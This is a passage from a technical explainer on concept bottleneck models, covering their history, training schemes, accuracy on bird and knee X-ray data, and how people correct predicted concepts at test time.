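# Concept bottleneck models: predicting through named attributes, and why they struggle to produce open-ended descriptions

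## What it means to predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of properties that people have named, such as "yellow breast" or "bone spur". It then computes its answer from those scores alone. Researchers build models this way so that a person can see which scores the answer is based on and correct any that are wrong.

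Bird identification is the usual example. The Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of neural network trained on it to identify species. The first predicted the species directly from the pixels, and its intermediate values had no names. It misidentified 17.5% of the photographs held out for testing. The second scored 112 attributes of the bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and predicted the species from those scores alone. Its most accurate version misidentified 19.9% of the test photographs, but each prediction came with 112 scores that a birdwatcher could compare with the photograph.

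Both networks are classifiers, programs that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes (here, species). Developers train a classifier by running it on examples that come with the right answer, called a label, and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error, called the loss. An ordinary bird classifier needs one label per photograph, the species. A CBM also scores concepts, which are properties with human-readable names, as an intermediate step. It therefore needs concept labels too, which record whether, or how strongly, each concept is present in each example. In image work, the concepts are mostly attributes, the describable properties of the thing in the picture. Concepts can be graded as well as yes-or-no. For example, Koh and colleagues used ten graded concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of a patient's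 arthritis from knee X-rays.

A concept predictor *g* maps the input *x* to a vector of *k* concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and a label predictor *f* maps those scores to a label, so that *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). In the bird model, *k* was 112 and *f* was a single linear layer. The layer has a weight for each attribute for each species. It adds up the weighted scores for each species, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. Because the prediction depends only on the scores, two photographs with identical scores must get the same label, however different they look.

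Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the species and the attributes side by side. Its error was 16.2%, lower than that of either of the other models. It is not a concept bottleneck model, because it does not use the attribute scores to predict the species. Changing "black wing" to "white wing" in its output does not change the predicted species, so a reader has no grounds for treating the attributes as the reasons for the prediction.

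A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from its concepts, but this design doesn't guarantee that the concepts are sufficient for the task. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, writes the hidden assumption that they are sufficient as *y* ⊥ *x* | *c*, meaning that, given the true concept values, the input holds no further information about the right label. This is fairly plausible for arthritis, since radiologists use the same ten or so signs when they assign the grade. It is less certain for birds, because no label predictor can separate two species that match on every concept in the list.

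### Three tasks that look alike

"Describing a bird" can refer to three different tasks, and a good deal of confusion about CBMs comes from conflating them. The first is predicting attributes from a list, where the model takes a photograph and gives a score for each of 112 attributes. The second is predicting a class from attributes, where the model uses only those scores, without the photograph, to choose one species name. The third is writing a free-form description, where the model composes text word by word, with no fixed list of things it may mention.

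The CUB photographs have annotations for all of these. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions*, asked crowd workers for ten one-sentence descriptions of every photograph. Each sentence had to be at least ten words long and describe only visible appearance, without naming the species. One worker described brown and white stripes all over the body and added that "its brown tail sticks up". The CUB form has boxes for the tail's shape, colour and pattern, but none for how the bird is holding it.

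Researchers also evaluate each task differently. They can check an attribute score against a concept label and a species against a species label, but a description has no single correct version, since ten workers can write ten different correct sentences about one bird. High accuracy on species is therefore no evidence that a model can describe birds. Researchers also cannot infer from a fluent description that the model used the properties it mentions to identify the bird.

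A CBM predicts attributes and then uses them to predict a class; it does not generate text. A programmer can use a template to join the highest-scoring attributes into a sentence, much as some early caption systems did, but the sentence can describe only attributes on the model's predefined list. Reed and colleagues noted that attribute lists in general need more and more attributes to make finer distinctions, and that they don't let people interact with the system in ordinary language.

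### Attributes in 2009, and again in 2020

The idea predates the term "concept bottleneck model." Three papers from 2009 used named attributes as an intermediate step between the image and the answer, each for a different reason.

*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. For each photograph, the system measured colours and edges in regions of the face and passed the measurements to 65 separate classifiers for traits such as "smiling", "gray hair" or "round jaw". A final classifier then compared the two lists of scores. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test made of news-style photographs, the system was right for 83.62% of pairs, better than any earlier method. Each trait needed at least 1,000 labelled examples, and the team gathered over 125,000 labels in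 a month for just under $5,000. The trait classifiers varied in accuracy, with 95% for smiling and 64% for wavy hair.

The same paper acknowledged that many cues to identity are hard to describe in words, or at least in a few words. So the team built a second set of classifiers that scored how closely part of a face resembled the same part of a reference person's face. These "similes" needed no trait labels, and alone they reached 84.14%, about the same as the 65 named traits. Combining the two sets raised the score to 85.29%, which suggests that each captured information the other missed.

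In *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) valued attributes because they could be reused across classes. With 85 attributes shared among 50 kinds of animal, a system could recognise a kind of animal without having any training photographs of it.

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) came closest to the question of description in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*. They proposed that computer vision should move from naming objects to describing them, so that a system could report "furry with four legs" even for an unknown animal. They labeled some 12,000 objects with 64 attributes covering shapes, parts and materials. Their system could also report that an expected part was missing, such as a bird's tail, or that something unexpected was present. Its reports of missing parts were right 68.2% of the time,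 and its reports of unexpected features 47.3% of the time.

Farhadi and colleagues ran into one difficulty that persists in the field: a detector can respond to something other than the attribute it is named after. In photographs of cars, buses and trains, wheels nearly always appear with metal, so a "wheel" detector may respond to metal and then fail on a wooden carriage. The attributes "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training collection and only 0.17 in a second collection, yet the two detectors' outputs on the second collection still had a correlation of 0.56. Training each detector only on features that separate, say, cars with visible wheels from cars without them reduced that correlation to 0.28.

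The other difficulty is that the named attributes can't always tell classes apart. A cat and a dog could agree on all 64 attributes, and even when a simple classifier received the correct attribute labels, it identified the object's class only 74% of the time. To compensate, the team added 1,000 attributes that were learned ways of splitting the data, for instance with cats on one side and dogs on the other. These helped the system distinguish classes, but they had no everyday names, which made the system somewhat less readable.

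Then end-to-end networks overtook this approach. Such a network is trained only on inputs and desired outputs, and its intermediate representations take whatever form best reduces the loss. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) turned each face into 128 numbers, none of them named, trained so that photographs of the same person land close together. The system scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an error rate about one fortieth of the best that Kumar and colleagues had managed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using named attributes, since FaceNet learned from at least 100 million face images and ran under test rules that allowed outside data. But anyone who only wanted accuracy now had little reason to collect attribute labels. Concept-based models survived mainly where training examples were scarce, and later in a few specialised tools such as one for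 diagnosing retinal disease.

Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with a method that works on nearly any modern network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a term to the loss that pulls each unit towards its concept label. They also compared several ways of training the two stages, which the next section covers. On the knee X-rays, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. On the birds, the concept models were wrong between 19.9% and 24.3% of the time, depending on the training method, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The bird result fits the persistent trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Knab and colleagues describe, but the X-ray result does not, most likely because medicine already had a good list of concepts. Research picked up quickly afterwards,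 and the survey by Knab and colleagues includes two CBM papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

### Explanations built in and explanations added later

Most networks in use have no concept layer, so people usually try to explain their answers after training, with a second model or a measuring tool. The test of such an explanation is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a developer might train an extra component on human-written explanations to produce a paragraph for each decision. The paragraphs may well be persuasive, but nothing in that training ties them to what the classifier computed.

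Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining a model after the fact. If an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. So it must differ from the model somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an explanation that matches every output can misdescribe how the model calculated them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model that uses race could imitate the predictions well and yield the explanation "because they are black", although the original model never used race. Rudin's other example is the saliency map, which shows which pixels a network relied on. For one photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly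 the same. They show where the network's evidence was, but not how the network used it.

The first step of that argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be partial and still true. For example, "This feature had no effect on the answer" can be true without replicating the whole model. It is hard, though, to tell which partial explanations are true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on stand-in measures whose results vary with the task and the model.

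After training an ordinary bird network, Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to it, which are small models that try to recover each attribute from the network's internal numbers. The probes got 9% of attribute values wrong, compared with 3% for the CBM. On the X-rays, the typical concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the CBM. A more serious problem is that even a probe that works only shows that information about wing colour is present in the network. It gives no clear way to change the wing colour alone and see how the predicted species changes, which takes one edit in a CBM.

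Even so, a CBM is transparent only from the concept scores onward. The concept predictor is usually a large network, as opaque as any other. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on the attributes that human annotators had marked in each bird photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with reported accuracies of over 70% for widely used concept models. Some of the gap may come from the annotations, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and because yes-or-no labels lose gradations that are visible in the image. Still, the gap is large, which means a "red wing" score may carry a good deal of information besides the redness of the wing.

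A birdwatcher can at least look for that kind of fault, because the form has the same 112 boxes for every photograph, each with a meaning that somebody settled before the model ran. But because the list is fixed, the form has no place for the raised tail. A longer list would need more labels and take longer to check, and it would still leave things out. Free text can mention the tail without needing a new box, but a reader can't tell from the words alone whether the tail influenced the answer.

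## The two stages and how they are trained

A developer can turn almost any image classifier into a concept bottleneck model. The classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, and the last one gives every class a score. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to *k* units, one per concept. Each unit still computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below. Only training links it to a concept, through an extra loss term that grows whenever the output of, say, the seventeenth unit disagrees with the concept label for "black wing". Everything up to and including the resized layer is the concept predictor *g*, and everything after it is the label predictor *f*.

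In the bird model, *g* was Inception-v3, a standard image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and *f* was a linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. The X-ray model paired another standard network, ResNet-18, with a three-layer *f*. A person can work through a linear *f* by hand, but not the three-layer one.

### A prediction worked by hand

In a model with three concepts and two species, *g* might score one photograph 0.9 for yellow breast, 0.7 for black wing and 0.2 for hooked bill. The linear layer turns these scores into a total for each species.

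| Concept | Score | Weight for A | Adds to A | Weight for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Black wing | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Hooked bill | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | 0.4 |

The model turns the totals into probabilities using softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here *e* to the 2.3 is about 9.97 and *e* to the 0.4 is about 1.49, so the probability of species A is 9.97 / 11.46, or about 87%.

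The terms in the table explain the model's choice, and they add up exactly to the totals. Yellow breast favours A by 2.7 points (1.8 against −0.9) and hooked bill favours B by 0.8, which leaves A ahead by 1.9. Black wing adds 0.7 to both totals, so it has no effect on the choice. A list of the largest terms for A alone would mislead the reader by ranking black wing second, so it is more useful to compare A's terms with the runner-up's. The weights can also be used to work out how the choice would change if a score were different. If the yellow-breast score were zero, the totals would be 0.5 for A and 1.3 for B, and the model would choose B with 69% probability.

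A three-layer *f* has no such table, because the effect of one concept can depend on the values of the others. A radiologist using the X-ray model can still adjust a score and see how the predicted severity changes.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Each training example consists of an input *x*, its true concepts *c* and the right answer *y*. *L* is the loss on the answer, and *M* is the loss on the concepts, summed over all *k* of them. Both use squared differences for the X-rays and cross-entropy for the birds. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct value. In the worked example, *L* is 0.14 if the bird is species A and 2.04 if it is B, so a confident mistake gives a large loss.

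Koh and colleagues compared three schemes for reducing these losses. The sums run over all training examples.

| Scheme | Concept predictor *g* | Label predictor *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimises Σ *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) | minimises Σ *L*(*f*(*c*), *y*) |
| Sequential | minimises Σ *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*) | then minimises Σ *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) |
| Joint | with *f*, minimises Σ [*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ *M*(*g*(*x*), *c*)] | the same sum, at the same time |

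In independent training, *f* learns from the true concepts and needs no images. When the model is used, however, *f* receives estimates from *g*, which include errors and values between 0 and 1 that were absent from its training data. The mismatch is large for the birds because Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same attribute labels. As a result, *f* learned from at most 200 different lists of zeros and ones.

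Sequential training removes the mismatch. The developer trains *g* first, as before, and then trains *f* on the scores that *g* produces. If the hooked-bill scores are unreliable, *f* can learn to give them less weight. The species labels still have no influence on *g*.

Joint training lets the species labels influence the concept network. Suppose the bird in the worked example is species A. The model gave 13% to B, which training aims to reduce. The push on each concept score is 0.13 times the difference between the two species' weights: 0.39 upwards for yellow breast, 0.52 downwards for hooked bill and zero for black wing. This push is the same whether or not the breast in the photograph is yellow, so joint training can encourage the network to encode extra species information in the scores. The concept loss counters this by pushing the scores towards the concept labels, with a strength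 set by the weight λ.

As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best task accuracy among models that still predicted concepts well, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The bird loss adds up 112 concept terms, so even at 0.01 they together weigh about as much as the species term. On the X-rays, which have only ten concept terms, a λ of 0.01 gave scores that no longer matched the true concepts well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and acknowledged that its results depended heavily on the choice.

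The concept scores can reach *f* as logits or as probabilities. A logit is the raw output of a concept unit and can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, σ(*ℓ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*ℓ*)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. In independent training, *f* learns from zeros and ones, so probabilities are the natural input. In the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues passed on the logits instead. The sigmoid shrinks differences at the extremes, so logits of 4 and 7 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.999. Koh and colleagues suspected that this makes training harder, and a joint bird model that passed on probabilities misidentified 22.4% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% with logits.

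Probabilities make it easier to correct a concept by hand, though, because a person can enter 1 for "present", while no particular logit has that meaning. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which builds models that request concept values from people, passes probabilities to the second stage under both independent and joint training.

### Results on knee X-rays and birds

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with or at risk of knee arthritis. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each representing one knee at one visit. They split the data by patient, so nobody's knees appeared in both the training set and the test set. They measured root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight. Concept errors are on a different scale from severity errors because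 the team rescaled each concept to have a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the average every time would give a concept error of about 1.

| Model | X-ray severity error | X-ray concept error | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
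| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Standard, layer not resized | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
| Concepts predicted alongside | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The standard network in the fourth row has the same resized layer as the CBMs, but no concept loss. It did about as well as a network whose layers kept their usual size, so reducing the image to 112 numbers barely reduces accuracy. Requiring those numbers to match the attributes is what lowers accuracy on the birds.

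On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models beat the standard network by 0.023, which is well outside the variation between training runs. The independent model's advantage is not clearly larger than that variation. The network in the last row, which predicts the concepts alongside the severity but doesn't use them to predict it, beat the standard network by 0.016. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having ten extra labels for every X-ray, rather than from the bottleneck.

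On the bird data, joint training cut the species error by more than four percentage points compared with sequential training, but attribute predictions were only slightly more accurate. The scores evidently became more useful for telling species apart without becoming much better descriptions of the birds. Saralajew and colleagues found a stronger effect in a network that computes each score from a small patch of the image. With joint training, they could predict species from the scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but attribute accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

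The table also lists the errors of the linear probes on the standard network. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues tried probes at several depths of the network and reported the best one. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true concepts, compared with 0.84 for the CBM. For the birds, the raw error rates make both methods look better than they are, because most attributes are absent from most birds and guessing "absent" is usually right. The F1 score corrects for this by counting false alarms and misses but giving no credit for correct "absent" answers. It was 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the CBM. The team also tried a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own intermediate features under training that encourages them to be interpretable. A probe on its X-ray features did no better than the one on the standard network (0.676 against 0.680). So a network that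 isn't trained to represent "bone spur" separately probably won't, at least not in a form that a linear model can read.

#### Learning from fewer examples

Concept labels are expensive, but they can reduce the number of examples a model needs. On the X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. On the birds, the sequential and independent models were less accurate than the standard network at every amount of data. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when data were scarce.

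Koh and colleagues offered a simplified mathematical account of when concepts help. Suppose the input has *d* dimensions, the *k* concepts are linear functions of it plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². They compared an independent CBM with a direct model by excess error, the error above the lowest achievable. With many training examples,

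excess error of CBM / excess error of direct model ≤ ((*k*/*d*) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11 / 1.1, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the excess error. This advantage shrinks as the concept labels get noisier, and it depends on the listed concepts being sufficient for the task, which is doubtful for the bird task.

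#### Changing the background

A network can learn to recognise a bird by its surroundings. To test for this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. For the test, the team shuffled the backgrounds, so robins might appear on grassy plains instead.

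The standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6% for the sequential one. The CBMs probably did better because many species share each attribute. Birds with black wings appeared in front of many kinds of background in training, so the background was a poor clue to black wings even though it was a perfect clue to the species. The CBMs still misidentified nearly half the birds, and their attribute error roughly doubled, to about 7%. The experiment was also deliberately extreme, and Koh and colleagues did not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

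### The accuracy gap in recent models

Published accuracies of recent CBMs on the bird photographs range from below 60% to almost 87%, and much of that variation has little to do with concepts. Most of these models start from a ready-made image encoder, a large network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a better encoder raises accuracy whatever the concepts are. Many then use a vision-language model such as CLIP to help score concepts. Such a model is trained on images and text together and can measure how well a phrase matches an image.

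Reported scores for the same method can differ widely. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) gives 66.8% on the birds for LaBo, a CBM from 2023, in a group of models with convolutional encoders, an older type of image network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) gives 81.0% for LaBo, a figure taken from the method's original paper. For the label-free CBM, another 2023 model, the two papers give 58.6% and 74.3% respectively. Cagliyan and colleagues warn that direct comparison is limited because the models differ in their encoders, in their concept lists and in whether the classifier can use image features.

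The unrestricted networks used as baselines also vary in accuracy. On the same birds, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports 78.3% for an ordinary fine-tuned network, *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.7%, and Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 91.9%. Galliamov and colleagues list a joint CBM at 70.8% and an independent one at 63.9%, both much further below their baseline than the 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues found. But their joint model had made only 100 passes through the training data. After 1,000 passes it reached 79.5%, while its attribute accuracy rose only from 95.6% to 95.7%.

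The gap also depends on the images. In the same experiments, the joint CBM scored 87.6% on a collection of animal photographs, against 89.3% for the unrestricted network. On the object collection that Farhadi and colleagues built in 2009, the joint CBM scored 79.7%, against 86.6%. Penalizing the amount of information that passes from the image into the concept scores raised the joint CBM's result on the object collection to 86.0%, almost closing the gap.

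In a more controlled comparison, Tapli and colleagues trained a CBM and a plain linear classifier on the output of the same encoder, so that the main difference was the concept layer. With ResNet-50, a convolutional encoder, the CBM reached 85.5% accuracy on a set of 100 everyday object classes, and the plain classifier reached 91.3%. The gap was wider on 365 kinds of scene, at 35.4% against 47.3%. With a much stronger encoder, the CBM nearly matched the plain classifier on the object classes, at 96.1% against 96.6%. The CBM's accuracy also depended on which vision-language model supplied the concept scores, ranging from 85.6% to 90.1% with ResNet-50 on the object classes.

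A small gap can also mean that the concepts contribute nothing. In several recent CBMs, both stages after the encoder are linear. If the encoder's output is *h*, the concept scores are *W*₁*h* and the class scores are *W*₂*W*₁*h*. Since *W*₂*W*₁ is itself a matrix, the two stages together are equivalent to a plain linear classifier on *h*. Tapli and colleagues showed that the concept names then matter little. They replaced the list with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law, and the models still scored above 85% on the 100 object classes. When they put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor, irrelevant concepts lowered the score by about 25 points. The CBM figures in the previous paragraph come from models that have this step and that learned partly by imitating the plain classifier's outputs, which added about three points on the object classes with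 ResNet-50.

Several recent designs match or beat unrestricted models, but their bottlenecks may carry more than concept scores. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* reports 81.8% accuracy on the birds for a concept embedding model, level with its unrestricted network. That model gives *f* a vector for each concept instead of a single score. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a model of this kind, it identified 76.9% of the birds, but they could identify only 69.7% from its concept scores.

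In *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that beat both a linear classifier on the same CLIP encoder and a version with a fine-tuned encoder. Their model learns which parts of the image to look at for each concept, so it has more trainable components than the linear classifier. Its concept training also relies on the class label, because the loss raises the scores of all concepts associated with the image's class, whether or not they are visible in the picture.

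*AnyBottle* (2026) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an encoder's activity as a few active features from a large learned set. It matched the accuracy of the unrestricted model it learned from on most of six image collections and came within two points on the others, often using a small fraction of the available features. This is good evidence that a narrow bottleneck can be accurate, but weaker evidence that a bottleneck of human concepts can be, because the network learned its features instead of taking them from a list drawn up in advance by birdwatchers or doctors.

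There has been less progress under the stricter training schemes. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 73.8% accuracy on the birds for a strictly sequential model with 112 concepts, and 72.1% with only 16. The first figure is close to the 75.7% that Koh and colleagues got from sequential training in 2020, though the two set-ups differ. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares several CBMs on the same CLIP encoders. Its own design roughly matched the unrestricted model in most cases, while independently trained models detected the concepts well but were less accurate on the task.

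## Correcting concepts at test time

Strict training lowers accuracy, and a major reason to accept this is that a person can correct the concepts the model predicts wrongly. In an intervention, the person replaces a predicted concept score with another value, and the label predictor *f* recomputes the answer. No other part of the model has to run again, and the model needs no retraining.

In the worked example, the model predicted species A with 87% probability, partly because it scored hooked bill at only 0.2. Suppose a birdwatcher sees in the photograph that the bill is plainly hooked and changes the score to 1. The hooked-bill term falls from −0.2 to −1 for species A and rises from 0.6 to 3 for species B. The other terms don't change, so the totals become 1.5 for A and 2.8 for B, and the model now predicts B with 79% probability.

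A smaller correction would also have changed the prediction. The two hooked-bill weights differ by 4, so any hooked-bill score above about 0.68 overturns A's lead of 1.9.

People can also enter a value they know to be false to see how the prediction depends on it. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who finds that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had scored the joint space as normal. They stress that such an edit changes a number inside the model, not the knee. Correcting a wrong swelling score, for instance, could improve the prediction even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and does not cause it.

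### Entering the correction

In a model that passes on logits instead of probabilities, a person cannot enter 1 to mark a concept as present and needs a substitute value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's logits on the training data if the concept was present, and the 5th percentile if it was absent.

Replacing a concept's logit with a percentile value can backfire. Suppose the 95th percentile for hooked bill is 4 and the model has correctly produced a logit of 7. A person who confirms that the bill is hooked lowers the logit to 4, which weakens the evidence for a concept the model already had right. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this can make predictions worse. Koh and colleagues suspected that this makeshift replacement partly explained why the sequential and joint bird models gained less from corrections than the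 independent one. A joint model that passed on probabilities instead of logits did respond better, although it started with a higher error.

The list of bird attributes has separate yes-or-no entries for a solid, a striped and a multi-coloured back, so a person who answers "striped" settles all of them at once. Koh and colleagues therefore sorted the 112 attributes into 28 groups by shared name prefix, and counted one answer about a group as one correction.

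Parts of the bird hidden from view are harder to handle. Koh and colleagues entered 0 for every attribute of a hidden part. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already scored every concept correctly, so corrections should have had no effect. The more concepts they "corrected", the more often the model misidentified the species, until the error was over seven times its starting level. For example, a black tern with its wings out of view gets a 0 for black wings, but the label predictor has learned that black terns have black wings. It is safer to leave the model's scores for hidden parts unchanged.

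### Results with a perfect simulated expert

In the original tests, Koh and colleagues used a program instead of people to correct concepts. It entered the true label for each concept it corrected, as an expert who never makes a mistake would. On the knee X-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger change than any difference between training schemes.

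The independent model did best once the program had replaced all ten concepts. Its label predictor was now receiving true values, as it had in training, whereas those of the sequential and joint models had been trained on estimates. Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, which a person can work through by hand, though the two were about equally accurate before any corrections.

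The joint X-ray model with λ at 0.01, whose scores matched the true concepts poorly, got slightly worse when the program entered the true values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also finds that correcting several concepts can raise a CBM's error. It attributes this to leakage, where the scores carry extra information that a correction removes.

On the birds, the independent model again gained the most, but accuracy rose little until the program had corrected several groups of attributes. The program chose the groups at random, so many of its answers were probably irrelevant to the photograph.

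The bird results are also optimistic because the "true" attributes were majority votes for the whole species. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but some photographs show white ones. Shin and colleagues found that for these birds, entering "black" leads to the right species, while the accurate answer, "white", can lead to a wrong one. The simulated expert therefore described the typical member of the species rather than the bird in the picture, which comes close to revealing the species.

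Correcting concepts may help less in real applications. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error on the birds fell to zero, but on a collection of skin photographs labelled by dermatologists it stayed at around 29%. For sequential and joint models, corrections on the skin images raised the average error. In artificial data where the team had hidden half of the relevant concepts from the model, about 13% of answers were still wrong after every available correction, because an expert can only correct concepts that the model includes.

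### Choosing which concept to ask about

Each correction takes an expert's time, so the order of the questions matters. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept. When they picked bird attributes at random, they had to correct 43 to halve the species error. When they started with the attributes whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the predictions are least certain, they had to correct only 12. The advantage was smaller when one answer covered a whole group of attributes. Halving the error then took 7 of the 28 groups when they started with the least certain, compared with 11 when they picked at random.

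Uncertainty is a cheap guide, but it ignores whether the concept makes any difference. In the worked example the score closest to 0.5 is black wing, at 0.7, and black wing cannot affect the choice between the two species. Another rule that Shin and colleagues tested estimates how much each answer would change the prediction:

expected change = (1 − *ĉ*) × *D*(absent) + *ĉ* × *D*(present).

Here *ĉ* is the concept's current score, read as the probability that the concept is present. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, used here to compare the species probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present with the model's current ones. The two rules give different orders for the worked example.

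| Concept | Score | Distance from 0.5 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Black wing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hooked bill | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The expected-change rule selects the bill first because a hooked bill, though unlikely according to the model, would change the answer. On the skin images, this rule did best of those usable in practice, though its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on the birds. It requires running *f* about twice for every concept, which is negligible compared with a dermatologist's time.

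Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helps more when the expert can make more of them on hard images and fewer on easy ones. In *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), the model receives simulated corrections during training and learns a policy for choosing which group of concepts to ask about next.

### Spreading one correction to related concepts

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept does not change the scores for the others. If a birdwatcher reports that a warbler is mainly yellow, the score for a yellow crown stays the same, even though a yellow crown is now much more likely.

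Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a small network that takes the partly corrected list and predicts the remaining concepts again. It never overwrites what the person entered, it learns from the concept labels the CBM already needed, and a developer can add it to a finished model. On the birds, a sequential model reached its maximum accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 corrections instead of 24. On a collection of animal photographs, accuracy reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. The added network also improves the choice of questions, because an answer about one concept makes the model more certain about related concepts, so the next question can cover something else.

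Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the relations between concepts into the concept predictor. Their model outputs a joint probability distribution over all the logits, including the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together. When a person changes one logit, each of the others changes by the same amount multiplied by the pair's covariance and divided by the variance of the corrected logit. For example, if "mainly yellow" has a variance of 2 and its covariance with "yellow crown" is 1.5, raising the "mainly yellow" logit by 4 raises the "yellow crown" logit by 3.

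A bad substitute value does more damage in such a model because moving one concept in the wrong direction also moves all the related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore replaced the percentile rule with a method that always moves the logit towards the person's answer, but only as far as the model's own uncertainty makes plausible. Before any corrections, the model was about as accurate as comparable CBMs, and it improved faster with the first few corrections, which are the ones an expert is likely to have time for.

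The same mechanism would spread a person's mistake to other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that human answers are not always right and leave that problem to later work. The model could also make errors on an unusual bird, because it fills in the concepts the person wasn't asked about based on which concepts usually occur together.

### Do people decide better with concepts?

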